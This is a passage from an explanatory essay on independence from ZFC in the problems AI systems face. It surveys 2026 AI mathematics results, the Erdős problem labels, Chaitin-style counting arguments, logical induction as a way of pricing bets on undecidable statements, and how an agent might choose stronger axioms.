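Many of the independent statements described so far came from people who were looking for independence, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would meet one by accident. A better sample would be a large set of questions that people asked for other reasons, with a record of how attempts to answer them turned out. In 2026, AI models began to produce such records.

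### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the about 4,000 open problems the company had given it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

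According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Of the results, 78 are counterexamples, and 42 per cent have complete Lean certificates. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

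Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the summary by Leech and colleagues mentions a problem that turned out to be independent, but this is weak evidence that such problems are rare. A statement that the model proved or refuted is not independent of the axioms it used, so any independent problems would be among the 3,800 or so that it didn't fully solve. The release alone is compatible with any share of independent problems from 0 to about 94 per cent.

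The true share is presumably well below the top of that range, because many earlier failures turned out to be temporary. In August 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). By October, its model had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

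The release also contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In the 2018 discussion of Aaronson's post on incompleteness, a reader suggested that a computer could simply add unproved conjectures to its axioms. Aaronson asked whether it should add the Unique Games Conjecture or its negation. The proof, eight years later, makes that choice unnecessary.

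Some problems stay open because people are trying to prove the wrong answer. Aaronson (2026) gives an example in *The Mathocalypse*. In 2007, he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any given operation quickly with the help of a suitable oracle. An AI model proved that it could, though most experts had expected the opposite.

Success rates also depend heavily on which problems people choose and how much effort they put in. The model solved or partly solved about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems, but Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent. Mathematicians tend to publish questions they think somebody might answer, so a list of open problems is not a random sample of mathematics, although it may be a fair sample of what an agent doing mathematics would work on.

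### Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them, and its database has labels for independence. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts the labels as they stood on 17 October 2026:

| Status | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 576 | proved, disproved or otherwise solved |
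| Open | 593 | no special status |
| Falsifiable | 25 | open, but a finite calculation could refute it |
| Verifiable | 7 | open, but a finite calculation could confirm it |
| Decidable | 8 | only a finite calculation remains |
| Not disprovable in ZFC | 6 | ZFC cannot refute it |
| Not provable in ZFC | 3 | ZFC cannot prove it |
| Independent of ZFC | 3 | ZFC can do neither |

Twelve of the 1,221 problems, or 1 per cent, have one of the last three labels. Almost as many, 11, have ambiguous statements.

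The twelve appear to come from the theory of infinite sets, and none seems to concern only finite objects. In Problem 501, which is typical of the area, each real number is assigned a bounded set of real numbers whose total length, suitably defined, is below 1. The question is whether there must be an infinite set of real numbers in which no number belongs to the set assigned to another. *Open-access mathematical research insights*, a site that copies entries from the database, reports that Stephen Hechler showed in 1972 that the answer is no if the continuum hypothesis is true. Since ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, it cannot prove that the answer is yes. If the assigned sets are closed, meaning that they contain all their limit points, the answer is yes without any extra axiom.

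Erdős proved in 1964 that the answer to a question from ordinary analysis depends on the continuum hypothesis. John Wetzel had asked about analytic functions, which are functions of a complex number that can be written as a power series near every point. He asked whether a family of these functions must be countable if its members take only countably many different values at each point.

If the continuum is larger than ℵ₁, the first uncountable size, then a family of analytic functions with only countably many values at each point must be countable. An uncountable family would contain ℵ₁ different functions, which form ℵ₁ pairs. Two different analytic functions agree at only countably many points, so there are at most ℵ₁ points where some pair agrees. The continuum has more points than that, so at some point all ℵ₁ functions have different values. If the continuum hypothesis is true, this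 argument fails, and Erdős constructed an uncountable family with only countably many values at each point.

Wetzel came across an independent statement by accident, without looking for one. In set theory itself, independence is a routine answer. Miller's *Some interesting problems* (2015), for instance, lists it as the answer to its first question. Independent axioms can even help prove theorems that don't depend on them. Erdős and Hajnal describe how James Baumgartner and András Hajnal answered several of their questions about colouring pairs of elements. Baumgartner and Hajnal first proved the result using an extra axiom, then used an absoluteness argument to show that it holds without the axiom.

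Finite examples are lacking partly because forcing, the main technique for proving independence from ZFC, leaves facts about whole numbers unchanged, so it can't show that a finite problem is independent. Such examples could also be missed because of how results are recorded. If somebody proved that one of the 25 falsifiable problems is independent of ZFC, its statement would be true, and the database might well list it as proved.

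The labels are also rough. Huschenbeth (2026) began a discussion, *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, in which Bloom warned that each status is only a summary, and sometimes a somewhat arbitrary one. Huschenbeth gives the example of problem 580, which is decidable and so cannot be independent. It still counts as open, probably because the remaining calculation is far too long for anyone to carry out.

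Since Willems's first snapshot, the number of resolved problems has risen by 224 and their share from 35.5 to 47.2 per cent. Each resolved problem lowers the maximum share that could be independent. If AI systems solved all but a few per cent of the finite problems, that would be much stronger evidence than exists now that independence is rare. If progress stopped at 70 per cent while the systems kept improving in other areas, independence would become a more plausible explanation for the unsolved ones.

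### A benchmark that allows for independence

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős to measure success on problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest, and each of the 68 tasks is to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean. A model works alone, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per task. In the first evaluation, in 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two tasks (3 per cent) and four other systems solved none.

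Some benchmarks of open problems ask for a particular object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that may not exist. The makers of one such benchmark estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems have no solution for this reason. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty by also accepting a proof of a conjecture's negation. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture could still be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation could be proved from them.

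They mention the possibility again for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate task for each number.

Although the problem is about infinitely many points, it reduces to a universal statement. In 1951 Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős used the axiom of choice to prove that a fixed number of colours is enough for an infinite graph if it is enough for every finite part. A computer can go through the finite graphs one by one, use Tarski's method to determine which fit in the plane with every edge of length 1, and check whether five colours are enough for those that do. So a proof that ZFC can't settle whether five colours are enough would show that they are, just as a proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent would show that it is true.

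A score of 3 per cent is little evidence that the other 66 tasks are impossible, because people had failed to solve these problems for decades and $300 buys a short attempt by comparison. The benchmark could become more informative if later models attempt the same tasks with larger budgets, since its makers chose the tasks before knowing which ones could be solved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from a well-understood series. Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement that uses only elementary mathematics. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Then the hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

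σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) · ln H(n).

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. If the left-hand side were larger for even one n, the hypothesis would be false, and a computer could confirm this by calculating to enough decimal places.

In the comments on Aaronson's 2018 post, one reader guessed that the hypothesis had a real chance of being independent of ZFC and of every large cardinal axiom under consideration. It was a reasonable candidate because it had long resisted proof and billions of calculations had produced no counterexample.

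OpenAI's October release included the partial result that no zero lies more than three-quarters of the way from the central line to the edge of the region where zeros were still possible. Until then, as Leech and colleagues explain, mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and several proof checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

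As with Fermat's last theorem, a Lean proof doesn't by itself show that weaker axioms would be enough. It does show that some large cardinal axioms settle the hypothesis, because Lean's universes correspond to fairly small large cardinals.

This is better evidence than most of the solved problems provide, because someone had named the hypothesis as a likely case of independence before anyone knew the answer. It is only one example, but no famous universal conjecture has yet been proved independent.

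### Equations with solutions in fractions

One result in the October release provides more independent statements. Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem concerns whether a polynomial equation has a solution in integers. Mathematicians had long wondered whether an algorithm could answer the same question for fractions. The two questions can have different answers. For example, 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but not in integers.

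The obvious plan was to find an equation that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions and use it to translate Matiyasevich's theorem, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof by OpenAI's model that doesn't define the whole numbers in this way. It shows that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release.

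As with Matiyasevich's theorem, it follows that any sound axioms that an algorithm can recognise leave open whether each of infinitely many equations has a solution in fractions. None of these equations has one, because substituting the solution into the equation would prove that it exists.

This doesn't mean that an equation from a textbook or an engineering problem is likely to be independent. An equation with one unknown has only finitely many fractions to try as solutions, because the numerator must divide the constant term and the denominator must divide the leading coefficient. There is also an algorithm for equations of degree 2 with any number of unknowns. For cubic equations with two unknowns, such as y² = x³ − 2, known methods usually work, although nobody has proved that they always finish. The independent equations may all be much more complicated than these.

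### Counting all statements and all programs

Some theorems appear to imply a much higher rate of independence than any list of open problems does. The best known concerns C(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any sound axioms there is a limit L such that the axioms cannot prove "C(x) is greater than L" for any particular x.

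The argument uses a program that goes through all proofs from the axioms until it finds one showing that some string has complexity greater than L, then prints that string. The program consists of the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits, and a fixed amount of other code, so it is shorter than L bits when L is large enough. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program that short can print, so it must never find one.

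But nearly all long strings are complex. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so more than 99.9 per cent of these strings have complexity at least n − 10. If n is greater than L + 10, "C(x) is greater than L" is therefore true for more than 99.9 per cent of n-bit strings, but the axioms can't prove it for any of them.

Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen argued in 2005 that this is typical. They showed that, for theories such as PA and ZFC, the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to 0 as n grows. However, this result depends on how one counts. In ordinary notation, adding a fixed number of symbols turns any sentence S into "S or 0 = 0", which is always provable. Such sentences make up a small but fixed share of all long sentences, so the provable share cannot tend to 0. The limit can only hold under another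 way of counting, such as comparing provable sentences with all strings of symbols, most of which are meaningless.

Similar padding produces independent sentences. If ZFC is sound, "ZFC is consistent, and (S or 0 = 0)" is independent of ZFC for every sentence S. Sentences of this form also make up a fixed share of all sentences. So neither provable nor independent sentences become negligible, but both shares come from padded sentences that nobody would write.

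Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov concluded in 2006 that, in one standard model of computation, an algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all programs. This sounds like the opposite of Chaitin's conclusion. The model is a Turing machine whose tape ends on the left, where the machine starts. If the machine moves off that end, the run ends but doesn't count as halting.

If the instructions of a machine with n states are chosen at random, each move is equally likely to be left or right as long as the machine keeps entering new states. Such a walk eventually goes past its starting point, and so off the end of the tape, with probability 1. A machine with a million states has about a 92 per cent chance of falling off within 100 moves, and only about a 0.5 per cent chance of repeating a state in that time. As n grows, the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state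 approaches 100 per cent. An algorithm can identify these machines by running each one until it falls off, halts or repeats a state.

These results are compatible because they count different things. Chaitin's theorem leads to a high rate of independence among claims that particular random strings have no short description, but people almost never need to prove such claims. In Hamkins and Miasnikov's model, the halting problem is easy because a typical random program runs off the end of the tape before it does anything interesting. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to the two-way tape that busy beaver researchers use, which has no end. An agent's questions come from code and conjectures that people or other programs produced for a purpose, rather than from random strings or random programs, so the problem lists are a better guide to them.

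### Why finding proofs stays hard

Open problems could still be hard for AI even if few of them were independent. Dean and Naibo argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* that significant open questions will remain difficult for automated systems despite advances in AI. Finding a proof amounts to determining whether some axioms imply a given statement. No algorithm can do this for every statement, at least for axioms strong enough for most mathematics, and even much simpler versions of the task can take far too long.

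Dean and Naibo supported the argument by observing that the successes they examined came from something like brute-force search and concerned statements that a single example could confirm. They knew of no significant universal statement that a machine had settled. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made that observation out of date, and no search through examples could have produced that proof.

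Their general argument, like the arguments from Rice's theorem, concerns every instance of a problem, not just the ones people care about. They acknowledge this, and accept that enough successes could make the argument seem obsolete. The events of 2026 go a good way towards making it seem so, though thousands of problems in OpenAI's list remain unsolved.

Limits on computation can make some statements impractical to settle even in a theory where none is independent. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, is an example. Its axioms settle every statement in its language, yet Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c > 0, any algorithm for the theory must take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n. A prover with a realistic time limit would fail on some of these statements however good it was,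 and its failures would look just like failures on independent statements.

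## How an agent can act on a question it cannot prove either way

An agent that has failed to find a proof usually can't tell whether the question is independent or merely hard. Often it doesn't need to know, because it can bet on the answer. How well this works depends on which outcomes the bet rewards.

### Three tickets

Suppose a dealer sells tickets on the 215-state machine that halts only if ZF is inconsistent:

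- Ticket A costs 1 and pays 100 if the machine ever halts.
- Ticket B pays 1 for each year in which the machine has not halted.
- Ticket C pays 100 if the machine never halts.

An agent deciding whether to buy ticket A needs to estimate the probability p that it pays. The expected profit is 100p − 1, so the ticket is worth buying if p is above 1 per cent. An agent who puts p at 1 in 10,000 values the ticket at 0.01 and declines.

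The machine is also extremely slow. At a billion strings a second, it would take about 40 trillion years to try every string of 100 symbols, even with a two-symbol alphabet, and a proof of a contradiction in ZF would presumably be much longer than 100 symbols. The buyer's best hope is that somebody finds a contradiction by other means. A short argument would then show that the machine will eventually reach it, and the dealer might agree to pay at once.

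To value ticket B, the holder only needs to forecast the chance of the machine halting in the years whose payments matter. Suppose the holder can collect for 50 years. If the chance of halting is one in a million each year, the ticket is worth almost exactly 50. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is still worth 48.7. Because the machine is so slow, even someone convinced that ZF is inconsistent should pay nearly 50. If the payments have no end date but the holder discounts future money by 3 per cent a year, the payments after year 200 are worth only 0.09 in total today.

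Watching the machine may show the holder that ticket C has lost, but it can never show that the ticket has won. The dealer could agree to accept a proof from a stronger system, but the ticket would then be a bet on whether such a proof exists.

According to O'Connor's *ZFC + Woodin Cardinals Consistent*, the set theorist Hugh Woodin claimed that nobody within 10,000 years would find a contradiction in ZFC plus infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a strong large cardinal axiom. He offered to resign his position if anyone did. O'Connor proposed the claim on a prediction exchange, where traders could put a price on it.

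### Uncertainty about calculations

Probability theory was designed for uncertainty about the world, such as how a hidden coin landed. It is harder to apply to logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what a known calculation will produce. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. If A implies B, the rules of probability make B at least as likely as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical fact, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner who followed the rules perfectly would then have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

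The usual argument for these rules is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows more mathematics than the customer can always sell the customer such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that a reasoner's probabilities withstand betting strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time.

### A market in mathematical statements

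Their method, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so a price of 0.3 means a probability of 30 per cent. Each day has three steps:

1. A theorem prover adds to a public list of theorems.
2. Programs called traders specify how many shares they would buy or sell at any given prices. On day n, a trader's computing time is at most polynomial in n.
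3. An algorithm sets the day's prices, and the trades go through.

A plausible world is any way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems listed so far, and a trader's holdings have a value in each such world. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains do not. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

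Suppose "the machine halts" stayed priced at 0.2 and "the machine never halts" at 0.3. A trader could buy ten shares of each for a total of 5. One of the two statements is true in every plausible world, so together the shares are worth 10. The trader could repeat the purchase and gain without limit, even though ZF never proves either statement. The two prices must therefore eventually add up to 1.

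To find suitable prices, the algorithm combines the traders, each with a spending limit, into one. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world, so its total gain stays below 1. Such prices always exist if orders change gradually as prices change. Without that condition, the statement "my price today is below 0.5" would have no stable price, because it would be worth 1 at any price below 0.5 and 0 at any other. When orders change gradually, the price settles so close to 0.5 that no trader can profit by guessing which side it is on.

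### Pricing the tickets

Every price in a logical inductor converges. The limit is 1 for a statement the axioms can prove, 0 for one they can refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for an independent statement. An independent statement's price can't converge to 0, because a trader could then exploit the market by buying one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The trader would never spend more than 1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares, all worth 1 in some plausible worlds.

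So if the theorem prover uses ZF and ZF is sound, the price of "the machine halts" never falls to 0, although the machine never halts. Suppose it settles at 0.02. Ticket A then looks worth 2. An agent that relied on this price could buy a ticket from the dealer every day and never receive a payment. This doesn't break the rule against exploitation, because the dealer would owe more and more in the plausible worlds where the machine halts, and ZF never rules those worlds out.

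Prices are much better forecasts when the question is whether the machine halts by a deadline. If the machine never halts, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the machine halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0. An agent needs this forecast to evaluate ticket B, and should also use it for ticket A if it only values payments that arrive in time to be useful.

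Logical inductors also recognise patterns among programs that do halt, which a rule assuming that no machine ever halts would miss, though it would give the same forecast here. If an efficient procedure generates an endless series of halping programs, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the n-th program halts" converges to 1, even if running the program would take far longer than n days. Logical inductors also assign sensible probabilities to facts that look random. If no efficient strategy can predict the digits of π far along, the probability assigned on day n to "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

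The approach in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is closer to the coin-toss estimate for Antihydra than logical induction is. It builds on a proposal to treat two quantities as statistically independent unless an argument shows a connection. This approach estimates a quantity directly from arguments about it, whereas a logical inductor gives weight to methods that have done well so far.

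### Relying on later estimates

Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it would give the statement at least about 95 per cent now. This doesn't hold for paradoxical statements about its own future probabilities, where a later estimate can be predictably wrong.

Self-trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because it concerns probabilities and allows small errors that shrink over time. It applies to later prices in the same market, so an agent would still need a reason to trust a successor that computes its estimates differently.

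### What the method can't do

Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors are not meant for practical use. The algorithm finds prices by brute force, and checking one set of prices for k statements can require going through 2ᵏ combinations of true and false. It also has no way to direct its computation toward the statement a decision depends on.

The guarantees concern the long run, so they don't show that today's price is sensible. A logical inductor would still be one if someone set all its prices to 0 on day 23. No algorithm can calculate in advance how long the price of each provable statement will take to get close to 1. If one could, a computer could determine whether any statement is provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that is still too low after the calculated date. One of the two searches would always succeed, but no algorithm can determine provability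 for every statement.

No computable method can become certain of every true universal statement after checking enough cases while also keeping its probabilities consistent in the limit. An agent that keeps its probabilities consistent in this way will therefore still have some doubt about whether the machine will ever halt, however long it watches.

Even so, logical induction shows that an agent can, in principle, assign sensible probabilities to independent statements. *Math for AI safety* contrasts logical induction with programs like FairBot, which get nothing from a proof search unless they find the proof they need within a set limit. A practical agent would presumably use rougher methods, as people do when they estimate the chance that ZF is inconsistent.

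### Choosing stronger axioms

An agent can also accept an axiom that settles the question. If it accepts that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it can prove that the machine never halts, so ticket A is worth 0 and ticket C is worth 100. A logical inductor can do this by using its prices conditional on the axiom, which also form a logical inductor.

Set theorists give several reasons for accepting large cardinal axioms. One is the idea that sets form in endless stages, so any description that fits the whole universe of sets should also fit some stage. This idea best supports the smaller large cardinals. Another reason is that the axioms have useful consequences. *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (Koellner, 2011) lists questions from several areas that ZFC left open. Large cardinal axioms settle one of them, about whether certain sets of real numbers are measurable, but not the continuum hypothesis.

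Large cardinal axioms also provide a standard way to compare the strength of theories from quite different areas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals*. Many set theorists are impressed that the theories people actually use seem to line up in a single order of consistency strength. Hamkins (2022) disputes this in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*. He constructs theories that don't fit the order, some of them by listing axioms "cautiously" and stopping if a contradiction turns up. He calls his examples natural "or as nearly natural as I can make them".

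Finally, years of work have produced no contradiction from the standard large cardinal axioms. This is evidence that they are consistent, since mathematicians have found contradictions in other proposals. For example, Kenneth Kunen showed in 1971 that an axiom proposed by William Reinhardt contradicts ZFC. An agent should therefore be less confident in stronger and less studied axioms.

Rival axioms are less of a problem for questions about halting than one might expect. Suppose one consistent theory proves that a program halts and another proves that it never does. The second must be right, because if the program did halt, the second theory could prove that too and would be inconsistent. The first is therefore unsound, like ZF plus "ZF is inconsistent", a theory nobody recommends using. So a disagreement about halting always depends on whether one of the theories is consistent.

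Someone who thinks that every set is constructible, for example, must reject measurable cardinals, another kind of large cardinal. But if they accept that ZFC plus a measurable cardinal is consistent, they can still trust its proofs that particular programs never halt. The same reasoning doesn't cover claims such as "this program halts on every input", because a consistent theory can prove such a claim when it is false or disprove it when it is true.

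A thread on the web forum LessWrong, *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, describes what stronger axioms add. An oracle that could tell whether PA proves any given statement could also tell whether any given program halts. This is because PA proves that every halting program halts and, if PA is sound, never proves this of a program that runs forever. The oracle could therefore determine whether ZFC proves a statement by checking whether a program that searches for a ZFC proof of it halts. In this sense, the consequences of PA already contain those of ZFC. One commenter concludes that stronger systems have more confidence, not more knowledge. PA can verify that ZFC proves a program never halts, but it can't conclude from this that the program never halts. An agent that moves from PA to ZFC can't calculate anything new, but it becomes willing to rely on what ZFC proves.

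### Why no process could complete arithmetic

Gödel hoped that people could keep finding new axioms, and thought it possible that "every clearly posed mathematical yes-or-no question is solvable in this way". His theorem rules out only an algorithm that lists these axioms, and random processes can easily do some things that no algorithm can. For example, no algorithm can produce arbitrarily long strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but tossing a coin almost always does.

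In *Forbidden Information*, Levin (2013) uses "completing" a theory to mean adding axioms until it settles every statement without contradiction, even if some of the answers are false. He describes an artificial theory that no algorithm can complete, although random choices between pairs of axioms complete it with 99 per cent probability. He then asks whether dice, human insight or anything else could complete Peano arithmetic (PA).

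His argument uses a definition of shared information. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, for a suitable programming language. The information that x and y share is

K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

or how many bits one saves by describing them together. Levin had shown earlier that running an algorithm on x, tossing coins, or mixing the two can't be expected to increase what x shares with a fixed target. Coin tosses produce k bits of information about the target with a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ.

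Levin proves that any method of answering all n-bit questions consistently with a completion of Peano arithmetic must share nearly n bits of information with the first digits of a number such as the probability that a program written by coin tosses halts. The probability that a randomised algorithm succeeds therefore shrinks roughly as 2⁻ⁿ.

Levin extends this to every physical process by postulating that a sequence with a short mathematical definition shares little information with any sequence that short directions can locate in the physical world. The postulate implies that no library, brain or computer that one can point to contains a completion of PA. Levin accepts that nobody can prove the postulate and compares it to the impossibility of getting power from uniform heat.

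If he is right, no AI system will ever finish choosing axioms. But an agent never needs answers to all n-bit questions, and the argument doesn't rule out finding good axioms for the few that affect its decisions.

### When a forecast isn't enough

Forecasts work less well for goals about an infinite future. Suppose the pump from the earlier example has no retirement date, and a fault in a billion years counts as much as one tomorrow. Choosing its controller then poses the same problem as ticket C. The agent can still use probabilities to choose, but no observation will ever confirm that it chose correctly. A goal such as "the pump runs on infinitely many days" is harder still, because nothing that happens in a finite time can confirm or refute it. Setting a retirement date or discounting the future removes the difficulty.

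Unbounded payoffs cause problems even when the question has a deadline. Suppose a ticket pays 1 for every step a program takes before it halts, and the chance that it halts after between 10ᵏ and 10ᵏ⁺¹ steps is 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each range adds at least 5ᵏ to the expected payment, so the total is infinite, and nearly all of it comes from runs too long for anyone to study. An agent that caps how much any outcome can be worth avoids this problem.

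Physics could also make infinite runs matter. Some solutions of general relativity contain regions where an observer could, in a finite time, receive signals from a computer that runs forever. Nobody has shown that such regions exist or that anyone could use them, and Levin's postulate implies that no usable device of this kind is possible. If one were built, ticket C would become an ordinary bet, because the device could report that the machine never halted. Harder independent questions would then matter too, such as whether programs that use the device ever halt.

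Finally, a designer can create the problem by requiring an agent to act only on proofs, as in the Löbian obstacle. Such an agent might refuse to pay 40 for ticket B because it cannot feasibly prove that the machine will run for another 40 years.

### Whether there is always an answer

On one view, "the machine never halts" must be either true or false even when ZF can't settle it. The whole numbers are a definite collection, so the machine either halts after some whole number of steps or never does. On this view, Ticket C's correct value is either 0 or 100, even if no one can prove which.

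The opposing view is pluralism. *Truth in Mathematics* (Koellner, 2009) compares it to the view that the discovery of non-Euclidean systems undermined the claim that Euclid's was the one true geometry. Pluralists think the independence results likewise undermined the claim that there is one true set theory, and some extend this to arithmetic. A participant in the LessWrong thread similarly doubts whether the "standard" whole numbers exist at all. He says that our belief in them rests on evolved intuitions about counting apples, and that such intuitions have misled us before.

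Pluralism is harder to defend for arithmetic than for infinite sets. Proofs are finite, so whole numbers can encode them, and "ZF cannot prove this" amounts to a claim about all whole numbers. Someone who doubts that such claims have definite answers should also doubt that there is always a fact about what ZF can prove, and so about which statements are independent.

The dispute doesn't matter for ticket B, or for ticket A with a deadline, because both sides agree about what happens in any finite time, but it does matter for ticket C and for goals about an infinite future. Even there, if time has no end and somebody could keep the machine running and supplied with tape, there might be a physical fact about whether it ever stopped.
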